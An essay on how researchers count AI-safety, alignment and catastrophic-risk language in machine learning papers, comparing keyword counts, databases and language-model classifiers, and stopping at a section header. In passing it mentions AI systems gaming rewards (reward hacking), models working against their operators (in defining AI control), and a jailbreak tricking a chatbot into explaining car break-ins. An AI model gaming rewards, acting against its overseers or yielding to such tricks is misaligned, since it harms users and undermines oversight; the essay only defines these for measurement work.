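# Counting catastrophic-risk language in machine learning papers, and what it shows about researchers' beliefs

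## The words, the papers and the question

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data, and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) comes from it. Since about 2019, several research groups have counted how often machine learning papers mention AI safety, alignment, existential risk, or responsible and trustworthy AI. They chart the number or percentage of such papers for each year.

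The line shows how many papers mention catastrophe, and researchers' beliefs, which nobody can observe directly, have to be inferred from it. A rise may mean that researchers are worrying more about catastrophe, and a fall may mean that they have changed their minds. But the counts themselves can mislead, because the words have several meanings and the people counting them count different things.

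### The vocabularies

The term *existential risk* comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they reach and by whether the victims could recover. He used the term only for disasters that reach all of humanity and are terminal, meaning they either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover. A permanent world dictatorship would count on most readings, even though humanity would survive. Bostrom's list of possible causes already included a badly programmed superintelligence, which he imagined turning the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem.

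*Catastrophic risk* is the broader term, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives it. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, trace the prominence of "global catastrophic risk" to a volume that Bostrom co-edited in 2008. There is no agreed threshold for how large the harm must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population affected. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on large AI developers, sets a much lower one. In the copy kept by AGORA (2025), an archive of AI legislation, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A tenth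 of humanity is about seven orders of magnitude more than 50 people, so two papers that both use the word "catastrophic" may be describing harms of very different sizes.

Machine learning authors took up these worries under another name, *AI safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the turning point that made the philosophers' concern an engineering agenda. That agenda included reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. By 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* was openly surveying the large-scale dangers, and it distinguished existential risks as those from which humanity could not recover.

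"AI safety" has always had a broad and a narrow sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the 2016 paper described its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems, a definition that doesn't mention catastrophe. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine learning safety with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad sense, in which the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They also document how often safety researchers and organisations speak as though only catastrophes from future systems counted.

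AI safety in the broad sense is any work on making AI systems reliable, robust, secure or harmless. *Frontier safety* is a convenient name for the narrow sense: work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophic harm from highly capable systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) divides the field differently, using "safety" only for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. That definition of safety would exclude a large group of papers that many counts include.

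*AI ethics* concerns the harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), it grew out of studies of systems already in use, which around 2018 and 2019 documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. It then gained its own conferences, the best known of which is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). *Responsible AI* and *trustworthy AI* are umbrella terms for fairness, privacy, transparency, robustness and safety, used mostly as headings. *ReproBridge* (2026), for example, groups interpretability, verification, safety, privacy and causality under "trustworthy ML". A paper under such a heading may therefore have nothing to do with catastrophe.

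The last term is *alignment*, which in its AI sense means making a system act as intended. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) finds the idea in a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. The term itself comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2014 called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Articles on the subject began to appear around 2012 and multiplied from about 2017. The paper also reports that the field still had no agreed definition of alignment.

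### Where the papers appear

Machine learning papers often appear first on arXiv, a free online archive. Moderators check that each submission is eligible, but no referee judges whether it is correct. A paper posted before peer review is called a preprint. Researchers usually also submit their papers to a conference, since conferences matter as much in this field as journals do in most others. The three main conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

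Peer review at this scale is imprecise. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) predicts that submissions to ICLR 2027 will pass 60,000. It also describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. This randomness averages out over thousands of papers, but it may not for a vocabulary that appears in thirty accepted papers a year, so a change of several papers from one year to the next could be chance.

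The main conferences are accompanied by workshops, which are smaller meetings on one theme, usually with lighter review. ICLR's *Downloads 2026* (2026) lists 40 events, including a workshop on the safety and security of AI agents and another on fairness across alignment procedures. A count of main-conference papers leaves out workshop papers.

A count of conference papers also leaves out research that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish themselves, and much of the debate about catastrophic risk, which happens on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, acknowledge that their review of mostly peer-reviewed work misses these sources. The omission affects some vocabularies more than others. If the people most concerned about extinction write on forums and the people working on robustness to noisy data write for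 conferences, the count will understate how concerned the field as a whole is about extinction.

### What every count has to decide

Counting risk language starts with choosing a *corpus*, the set of papers to count over. Conference proceedings have a clear boundary and a known total. ArXiv has more papers and gets them sooner, but Roytburg and Miller left it out, partly because preprints have not passed peer review and partly because the same paper may also appear at a conference and be counted twice. ArXiv's rules also change. In October 2025, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment, so they probably discuss extinction more than a paper on faster training does. A drop in such discussion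 on arXiv after that date could therefore result from the new rule.

The next choice is how much of each paper to search. Titles and abstracts are short, easy to obtain and similar in form from year to year. They contain what the authors chose to emphasize, as Silva says of that study's own data. Searching only these misses a paper that mentions catastrophic risk only once, in the last paragraph of its introduction. A full-text search finds that paper, but also papers that mention the subject only to dismiss it or that cite a paper with the phrase in its title. Jehn and colleagues searched titles and abstracts, plus full text where the database had it. This finds more papers, but if two papers use the same wording, the search may find only the one the database holds in full.

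Papers of a given kind can be reported as a raw number or as a *share*, which is that number divided by all papers in the corpus that year. The choice can reverse the direction of a trend. By Silva's tally, the three main venues together accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025. A topic that filled 1% of the programme in both years would have gone from 37 papers to 123, so a chart of raw numbers would show it more than tripling although its share stayed the same. If the topic had instead gone from 37 papers to 74, its number would have doubled while its share fell from 1.0% to 0.6%.

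| Imagined topic | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace with the field | 37 | 123 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Doubles in number | 37 | 74 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Both figures are true, but the number is the better guide to how much work exists, and the share to how much of the field's output the topic takes up. The problem is worse on arXiv. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports that computer science papers there grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023 while formal publications in the discipline only doubled, in part because more authors began posting preprints. Almost any word will seem to become more common in a raw count over those years.

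The last choice is the rule for deciding which papers belong. The easier method is to count any paper that contains a word from a list of keywords. The other is judgement, by a human reader or by a language model that reads the abstract and applies a definition. The conferences' own subject headings don't solve this problem, because they mix the vocabularies. In the lists that *InnoEval* (2026) reproduces, ICLR in 2025 puts alignment, fairness, safety and privacy into one category, and NeurIPS groups safety with fairness, privacy and strategic behaviour.

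Classifying papers by judgement handles context better than matching keywords does, but the results then depend on how the categories are defined. Silva, who calls the definitions the study's main design decision, assigns each paper exactly one main class, uses the narrow sense of safety, and classes most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started with all AI papers containing a word that begins with "safe", "robust" or "align", then read them for relevance. The two procedures would classify a great many papers differently even if both were applied without error.

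### The case of "alignment"

The rule sometimes counts a paper that is not about the topic (a *false positive*) or misses one that is (a *false negative*).

A keyword search for "alignment" can return irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. In machine translation, the word means matching the words of a sentence with their counterparts in another language. In medical imaging and computer vision, it can mean registration, which is laying one picture over another so that the same points coincide. The search picks up both uses, though neither has anything to do with human values. It can also miss a paper on reward hacking or scalable oversight, which may never use the word.

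Even within AI, "alignment" covers several aims. *Position* (2024), a review of research on human-AI alignment, finds that researchers variously align systems to instructions, intentions, preferences and values. These aims can conflict, since a system can follow an instruction literally and still defeat the intention behind it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that much contemporary alignment research addresses concrete problems in existing systems. A leading method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A paper that uses this method to make a chatbot more concise is an alignment paper by its own description. Whether it belongs in a count of concern about misaligned AI depends on how the count defines that concern.

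Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, show how much sorting is needed to find papers about alignment. They searched 37,260 English abstracts from an archive of language-processing papers for seven terms, including "alignment", "value", "feedback" and "preferences". They had already dropped "norm" because it brought in too many irrelevant papers. Requiring at least two matches left 1,089 papers, and removing groups plainly on other subjects, such as medical text and code generation, left 790. Three annotators then read every remaining title and abstract and found 497 papers with an alignment focus, fewer than half of the 1,089 keyword matches. Because the annotators read only papers that had passed the earlier filters, the study doesn't estimate how many alignment papers the keyword search missed among the other 36,000.

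Rare topics suffer most. Let *p* be the true share of papers on a topic, *r* the fraction of those that the rule catches, and *f* the fraction of all other papers that it catches by mistake. The share that the count reports is then

*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If a topic occupies 1% of papers, and a rule catches 80% of those papers and wrongly catches 1% of the rest, then a count of 10,000 papers will include 80 true cases and 99 false ones, for a reported share of 1.8%. If both rates stayed fixed, the trend might still be in the right direction. But if researchers in other areas start using the word, and the rate of false matches rises from 1% to 2%, the reported share climbs to 2.8% with no change in the topic. The same error can affect counts of "existential risk", because people use the phrase for many kinds of threat. Jehn and colleagues had to discard papers that used it about a patient's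 illness.

### From words to beliefs

Even if all of this were done correctly, a chart of catastrophic-risk language in machine learning over time would describe the papers rather than their authors' beliefs. An author may believe that AI could end in disaster and leave it out of an abstract on optimisation because it isn't relevant there. Another may think the idea absurd and still write "safety" because reviewers and funders like the word. Either could change vocabulary without changing their mind, or change their mind and keep the same vocabulary.

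The authors who submitted in 2017 and 2025 are also mostly different people. *Behind the Paper Explosion* reports that the number of distinct authors submitting to ICLR grew 25-fold between those years, so at most one in 25 of the 2025 authors can have submitted in 2017. The language in the papers could therefore differ between the two years without any author having changed their mind.

According to one popular story, catastrophic-risk vocabulary became more common in machine learning as researchers grew worried, then less common as they stopped worrying. Publication counts can test whether use of the vocabulary rose and later fell, provided that the corpus, the definition and the denominator stay the same. Testing whether researchers' beliefs changed requires evidence from the researchers themselves, such as their explanations of why they wrote as they did and their answers when asked what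 they believe.

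## Keyword counts in databases and conference proceedings

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a commercial index of peer-reviewed literature, for documents with the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They removed duplicates and unrelated items, merged different spellings of the same institution, and sorted the remaining 608 papers by year. The papers span 1995 to June 2025. About 47 date from 2021 and 198 from 2024, so output roughly quadrupled in three years.

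The study gives each year's papers as a percentage of the 608. Those percentages show when the safety papers appeared, but not whether safety's share of AI research grew, because the study doesn't count all AI papers. The study also describes the 608 as the most cited publications from the search. If the search returned more, the missing papers would mostly be recent ones, which have had little time to collect citations, so the true rise would be steeper.

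A query this short brings in few irrelevant papers but misses a great many relevant ones. In an older essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, BellardiaLemonus searched several databases for exact phrases, covering 2000 to 2022. On arXiv, "AI safety" returned 67 results, compared with 50,513 for AI in general, or one in 754. Metaculus had also asked its users to forecast how many arXiv papers would appear on "AI safety, interpretability or explainability" in the year to January 2022, and the count turned out to be 560. That is about eight times as many papers in one year as the narrower query found in 23 years.

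The counts also depended on the database. The same phrase returned 55 results in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and 265 in Google Scholar. AI safety made up one in 2,283 results in Google Scholar. BellardiaLemonus called the exercise a first-pass search, and it is best read as one, but it does show that safety research was tiny by any of these measures until recently, although activity had been increasing since about 2015.

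Later counts have mostly used longer lists of terms. These match more papers, including more irrelevant ones, so the matches also need to be checked.

### The AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts papers on responsible AI at six conferences. Four are general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), and the other two are FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The number of papers rose every year, from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025.

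According to its appendix, Stanford HAI got these numbers by collecting papers from the conferences' websites and searching them for keywords in four groups. The fairness group includes "discrimination", "justice" and "group fairness". The privacy group includes "differential privacy" and "machine unlearning", and the transparency group includes "interpretability", "causality" and "auditing". The security group, which the report's charts label "security and safety", includes "safety", "red teaming" and "adversarial attack", but also "cybersecurity", "fraud detection" and the word "attacks" on its own. People then checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model screened the rest by title and abstract.

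This second step can remove false matches, but any paper the keywords missed stays out of the count. The keyword list omits "existential risk", "extinction", "superintelligence" and "alignment", so a paper warning that AI could end humanity would be counted only if it also used a word like "safety". A paper on catching credit-card fraud would match the keywords, and would stay in the count if the language model classified it as relevant.

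So the AI Index measures something much broader than concern about catastrophe. It still shows how much space the main conferences give to risks of all kinds. The share of papers is a better measure of this than the number, because proceedings have grown so much. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though one of the five did not meet in 2014.

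According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, compared with 67% at FAccT and 55% at AIES. Stanford HAI describes the share at the general conferences as flat since 2019, but AAAI's fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, a difference of roughly 160 papers at a conference of that size.

The yearly changes are easier to see when the six conferences are combined. The shares below are the AI Index's counts divided by the total number of accepted papers, based on Silva's figures for each conference.

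| Year | All papers | Responsible AI | Share | Security and safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,417 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2021 | 6,253 | 644 | 10.3% | 215 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 6,646 | 696 | 10.5% | 285 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 8,580 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 11,738 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 15,945 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 4.0% |

The two sources may differ slightly in which papers they count as part of a conference. But multiplying the AI Index's 2025 percentages by Silva's totals gives about 1,480 responsible-AI papers, close to the published 1,521, so the shares should be roughly right.

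The number of responsible-AI papers never fell, but their share climbed until 2023 and then dropped most of the way back. This rise and fall, shown in the fourth column, has little to do with catastrophe, although it could be read as a vocabulary entering the field and leaving it. The peak came largely from papers on transparency and explainability, which fell from 4.6% of all papers in 2023 to 2.5% in 2025. The number of security and safety papers was low in 2023 and then nearly doubled.

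Stanford HAI calls security and safety the largest and fastest-growing area of responsible AI. It had the most papers in 2025, with 641, and gained the most that year, but privacy grew by 33% while security and safety grew by 23%. One paper can fall under several topics, so the topic counts for 2025 add up to 1,756, which is 235 more than the number of papers. Security and safety's share of these topic labels fell from 47% in 2019 to 37% in 2025.

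The national origin of the papers also changed abruptly. The AI Index counts 788 responsible-AI papers from the United States in 2024 and 394 in 2025, while China's count rose from 322 to 812. The report describes this reversal as sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. The American count fell by exactly half in a year when the total grew by 19%, which is odd, and an error or a change in how the team recorded affiliations seems possible. If the figures are correct, largely different people wrote the papers in the two years.

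Other counts of the same kind of proceedings give different results. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks that its authors think researchers neglect, also searched titles and abstracts for keywords. It found about 600 papers on AI safety in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. Its 2025 share is three times the AI Index's share for security and safety, which fell from 4.3% to 4.0% over the same period. The most likely reason is that the two counts used different keywords, though they may also have covered different conferences. Silva, who used a language model and a narrow definition, found a much steeper rise, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

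Even the rising share that *Brainrot* reports is poor evidence of growing worry about extinction. The largest group of its safety papers was about "information hazards". Only 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025 were about deskilling or addiction, the risks that interested its authors. A total for "AI safety" can grow by more than a thousand papers while most of the dangers it covers get almost no attention.

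### The Research Almanac

Conference counts leave out journals and most smaller meetings. The Research Almanac, an online dashboard from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers far more, drawing on a collection of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of AI was growing too.

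ETO trained a classifier to find safety papers for the Almanac instead of matching keywords. A classifier is a program that learns from examples which articles fit a definition, so it can find safety papers that never use the expected phrases. ETO's definition is deliberately very broad, covering safety, security and related concerns. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes accepts papers it shouldn't, and treats all its safety figures as estimates.

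Because only about 2% of AI papers are classified as safety research, even a low error rate could substantially inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in 200 of the AI papers unrelated to safety, about 11,000 of the 45,000 articles, or about a quarter, would be misclassified. ETO does not claim an error rate of that size.

The corpus can also change. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes an update that moved the window forward to 2019–2024 and added better data on authors' institutions. The new tables list 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12%. Both percentages imply a world total of about 56,000. The update also puts AI research on medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles overall, of which safety would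 be nearly 3%.

The rise in safety's share from 2% to 3% between ETO's two releases could come from changes in how ETO compiled the figures instead of from the research. In the earlier release, 30% of about 45,000 articles had American authors, or about 13,500. The later release has fewer articles with American authors, although it drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Replacing an early year with a later one should have raised the American total, so ETO must have changed the data or the way it assigns authors to countries.

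The comparison is safer within the newer release, and it shows that growth was very uneven across countries. From 2019 to 2024, safety output grew by 365% in China and 1,481% in India, compared with 66% in the United States. A large part of the increase therefore came from places that had published little on the subject before.

### Safety papers on arXiv

The number of safety papers on arXiv has grown even faster. Adding up the results of a separate query for each topic, such as interpretability or scalable oversight, is the simplest way to count them, and it counts a paper twice or more when topics overlap. A paper on constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, will often also match a query for learning from human feedback. A paper on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, will often also match a query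 for interpretability.

Joining all the safety phrases with "or" in a single query avoids double counting, because arXiv then returns each paper once, however many of the phrases it contains. This search finds 351 safety papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025, an elevenfold increase in four years.

These are raw counts, and arXiv was growing too. BellardiaLemonus fitted a growth rate of about 51% a year to arXiv's results for AI in general, which compounds to a little more than fivefold over four years. If AI preprints kept growing at that rate until 2025, safety's share of them would have about doubled. This estimate is crude because it extends a trend that ends in 2022, but AI preprints would have had to grow by more than 80% every year for safety's share not to have risen.

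The wording of the query affects the count as much as removing duplicates does. Many people consider "interpretability", the study of why a model produces the outputs it does, part of AI safety. But the search term matches papers from almost all kinds of machine learning, because authors in every area like to call their models interpretable. The count falls severalfold when the query instead uses narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" (the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings) and "sparse autoencoders" (a tool for separating a network's activity into recognisable features). The narrower count still rises steeply, from 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025, so in this case the growth was not just a product of the broad search term.

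The keyword "truthfulness" did worse because it returned papers on whether language models get their facts right. That research is mostly ordinary natural language processing and is hard to separate from work on deception or honesty.

A less obvious error is to broaden the query partway through the count. If a researcher first searches titles for one exact phrase, later adds synonyms, and later still includes abstracts, each change raises the total, and part of the increase comes only from the broader search. It is safer to settle on the final query first and then run it over every year.

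Even a fixed query counts old and new topics differently, because researchers often do the work for years before agreeing on a name for it. "Agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason and act, was a central part of early AI safety, but the phrase barely appears on arXiv before 2024. Its curve therefore suggests a new subject, even though it is one of the oldest in the field and has shrunk by most other measures.

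The counts so far use the word "safety" for very different quantities of work:

| Count | Where it looked | How it chose papers | Papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BellardiaLemonus | arXiv | One exact phrase | 67 in 2000–2022 |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | Two exact phrases | 608 from 1995 to June 2025 |
| Stanford HAI, security and safety | Six conferences | Keyword list, then checks | 641 in 2025 |
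| *Brainrot* | Conference proceedings | Keyword list | Over 2,000 in 2025 |
| Combined query | arXiv | Many safety phrases, each paper once | 3,813 in 2025 |
| ETO | Large collection of English-language articles | Trained classifier | About 45,000 in 2018–2023 |

Every count with a yearly series shows the number of papers rising. But their levels differ by far more than any one count changed over time, so comparing an early figure from one with a late figure from another would be meaningless.

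### Topics that rise, merge or fade

Work on learning from human feedback grew even faster. A query for this method and its close relatives, such as reward models and preference optimisation, finds 25 arXiv papers in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. The method grew out of safety research, as a way to give a system goals that are hard to write down. It was also very good at making chatbots useful, and developers adopted it as a standard stage in training commercial language models. This history shows why trends in the use of a word can differ from trends in the work associated with it.

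Most of those 1,777 papers probably have little to do with the original worry. They number almost half as many as the combined safety query found for that year, so including or excluding them makes a large difference. Counts of papers on this broad subject also vary with how it is defined and which corpus is searched. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which groups papers in a large database by topic, reports only that "preference alignment" had passed 200 papers a year by 2025.

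Learning from human feedback is now part of mainstream machine learning. If people stopped describing it as safety work, a count that relied on the word "safety" would fall even as the research expanded. Something similar happened with reward modelling, the part of the method in which a program learns to predict human preferences. It largely disappeared as a separate safety topic after 2017, but many papers on it still appear as part of learning from human feedback.

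Other topics have simply become more common, including interpretability, AI control (the search for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators), and tests for dangerous capabilities. A few have faded, among them agent foundations and the broad philosophical study of humanity's long-term risks. The decline of these two is the closest thing in the record to catastrophic-risk vocabulary disappearing from the field, since both developed around the fear that AI could destroy humanity's future.

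The evidence that foundational and strategic work faded is weaker than it looks. Some of it comes from a timeline of the field with 323 entries from 2005 to mid-2026, covering events such as new organisations, publications and grants. Such work makes up 67% of the entries for 2005–2013 and 6% for 2024–2026. But those percentages represent six of nine entries in the early period and about five of about eighty in the late one. The number of these events hardly changed, and their share fell because the timeline has many more entries of other kinds in the later period.

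Some of the growth in timeline entries is real, and some comes from how people compile timelines. Compilers can easily document recent years in detail from live websites, but for 2008 they depend on what later retrospectives mention. The number of entries for a given year therefore depends on how hard the compiler looked as well as how much happened. A share calculated from these entries has the same problem, because its denominator also depends on the compiler's effort.

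None of this rules out a real decline in philosophical work on extinction. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a major centre for that work, closed in 2024. But one institute's closure doesn't show how often machine learning papers mention extinction.

### Declines that came from the data

A fall in keyword counts would be the main evidence that machine learning researchers had stopped using certain terms, but several counts have fallen for reasons unrelated to what researchers were writing.

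One collection of alignment papers showed publications on arXiv dropping after 2020. The compilers had taken many of the papers from reading lists, most of which dated from 2020 or earlier, so the collection missed later papers. They corrected the published dataset once they understood the cause, but anyone who had seen only the first chart could reasonably have concluded that interest in alignment was fading just before it grew rapidly.

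Search engines produce the same effect. In the Metaculus essay, Google Scholar's results for AI and for deep learning began to fall sharply in 2018, though research on deep learning did not shrink and arXiv's results for the same terms kept rising. BellardiaLemonus suspected that Google Scholar had been picking up material that wasn't research. Whatever the reason, a fall in one search engine's results is not enough to show a fall in the literature unless a second source confirms it.

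People most often misread these counts because the final year is incomplete. Azmi and colleagues count about 198 papers for 2024 and 120 for 2025, so a chart of their numbers ends in a steep drop. But they collected the data in June 2025. At the same pace, the full year would have brought about 240 papers, and probably more, since databases take time to add new work. They explain this in the paper, but someone who copies the chart can easily leave out the explanation.

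### The count nobody seems to have made

The most direct way to test whether catastrophic-risk vocabulary entered and left machine learning would be to count the terms "existential risk", "extinction", "superintelligence" and "loss of control" in each year's papers. Nobody appears to have published such a count for arXiv or the main venues. The popular story may be right about the rise, the fall or both, but it isn't based on yearly counts of these terms.

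The nearest published figures give only a sense of scale. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, covers 81 peer-reviewed papers from Scopus and Web of Science, another large index. A review includes only selected papers, so 81 is not the size of the literature, but it suggests that the literature is small compared with the tens of thousands of safety articles in the Research Almanac. Research on global catastrophes of every kind, including those unrelated to AI, comes to around 150 documents a year.

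The larger counts can't replace the missing count of catastrophic-risk language. The 2025 AI Index counted 641 security and safety papers. As long as those papers kept the word "safety", the total would be the same whether the researchers had all deleted mentions of extinction from their first drafts or had never thought about extinction. These totals could grow while catastrophic-risk language became more common, became less common or hardly appeared at all.

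The count would not be especially difficult. Silva has already collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and a phrase search over them would take minutes. The count would also need abstracts from before 2020, because the vocabulary may already have been in use by then. A second search over full texts would catch passing mentions. Someone would then have to read the matches, because "extinction" is also a term in biology and in the psychology of learning, and "loss of control" can describe a skidding car.

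Small counts would still be a problem. If 30 abstracts in one year's proceedings contain "existential risk", and authors choose the phrase independently of one another, chance alone will typically move that number by five or six, which is about the square root of 30. In another year's proceedings of the same size, the count would have to fall to around 15 before chance became an unlikely explanation. ArXiv would provide larger counts, but its rules and contributors change more than a conference's do.

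Authors can also replace one phrase with another. If "existential risk" became rarer while "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control" became more common, a search for the first phrase alone would make concern appear to decline even if only the wording had changed. The count would need to report each phrase separately, along with the number of papers that use any of them.

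## Language models as classifiers of conference papers

A human reader can tell from an abstract what an ambiguous keyword means, but reading the 69,290 abstracts in Silva's collection at two minutes each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Language models can do the reading instead, and in 2026 two teams used them to count safety papers at the large conferences.

### From a definition to a label

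Researchers define what counts as safety in a prompt, the instructions that accompany each title and abstract, and the model assigns the paper to the category that fits best. Silva used four categories: AI ethics, AI safety in the narrow sense, reliability, and general machine learning. The safety category included work on aligning, securing and interpreting highly capable systems. Reliability covered work on the robustness, uncertainty and explanation of narrower models, and everything else went into general machine learning.

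Many papers fit two of these definitions, so the prompt also needs rules for borderline cases. Under Silva's rules, a method for learning from people's records without exposing those records counts as ethics, but an attack that extracts training data from a language model counts as safety. Research on how models represent information counts as safety even if it studies only toy models, while research on explaining decisions to the people they affect counts as ethics. Attacks that fool a model count as reliability if the model is an image classifier and as safety if it is a chatbot.

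Silva classified the papers in two passes. For the first, Silva ran a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on every paper and instructed it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because a later check could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover lost ones. The model kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers, 12.1% of the corpus. The second pass applied a prompt of about 4,100 words to only those papers; running it on the whole corpus would have cost about five times as much. This pass scored how central the concern was to each paper and recorded the paper's topic, methods, evidence and any harm it mentioned. Silva then dropped the papers that mentioned ethics or safety only as a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

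An imaginary abstract might describe a trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to break into a car. The first pass should label it safety, because the target is a language model. The second should record safety as the abstract's main goal, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as its topic and probably automated scores as its evidence. It should also record that the abstract mentions no harm to people or social groups, because Silva's instructions for that field exclude generic "harmful content". They also exclude catastrophic risk, unless the abstract mentions an ordinary social harm as well.

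Silva ran both passes at a setting that lets the model's answers vary between runs. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* tested how much this variation matters for a different task, judging how reproducible papers are, by repeating the classification five times. The model labelled some papers differently between runs and gave others the same wrong label every time. Repetition can therefore expose unstable labels, but finding consistent mistakes requires a comparison with another model or a person.

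### How far to trust the labels

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the fraction of papers on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the fraction on which chance alone would make them agree, given how often each rater uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Silva follows the convention that values from 0.41 to 0.60 show moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement, and anything higher almost perfect agreement.

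As a check, Silva ran the same prompts on samples of 400 and 454 papers using Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed much less on whether ethics or safety was central enough for the paper to stay in the count, matching 85% of the time but with a kappa of only 0.46.

Raw agreement is 85% but kappa is only 0.46 because most papers pass this test, so two raters who passed papers at random would still often agree. Silva's main model passed 77% of them. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.72, which means that Gemma passed roughly nine papers in ten. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to a dominant label, is 0.79. One of the study's two authors then read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the main model on 29 of them. The lower kappa therefore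 seems to come mostly from Gemma passing too many papers.

The main model did worse on the disputed cases from the first pass. The human reader sided with Gemma on 18 of 30, and all 18 were papers that the main model should have dropped, such as work on "bias" in the statistical sense of a systematic error in an estimate. Across all the labels the human reader checked, the main model was right in 96 of 131 disagreements, or 73%. Its overall accuracy should be much higher than that, because the two models usually agreed. But the check missed any paper that both models mislabelled, because the human reader saw only their disagreements.

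Safety may be an especially hard label to apply. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, had one person and two language models sort the 144 papers of a workshop on trustworthy language processing into six overlapping categories. For privacy, kappa between the person and each model was 0.88. For "machine ethics and safety" it was 0.53 with one model and 0.51 with the other, the lowest of the six. Rarity, which tends to lower kappa, can't be the reason, because there were even fewer privacy papers. One disputed paper was about classifiers that make judgements "explicitly aligned with human values". The person put it under ethics and safety, one model put it in none of the categories, and the other put it in three.

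Gupta and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to overlap between the categories. For example, a paper about attacks that weaken a chatbot's safeguards belongs under both robustness and safety, and a more capable classifier would not remove that ambiguity.

### Two steep curves

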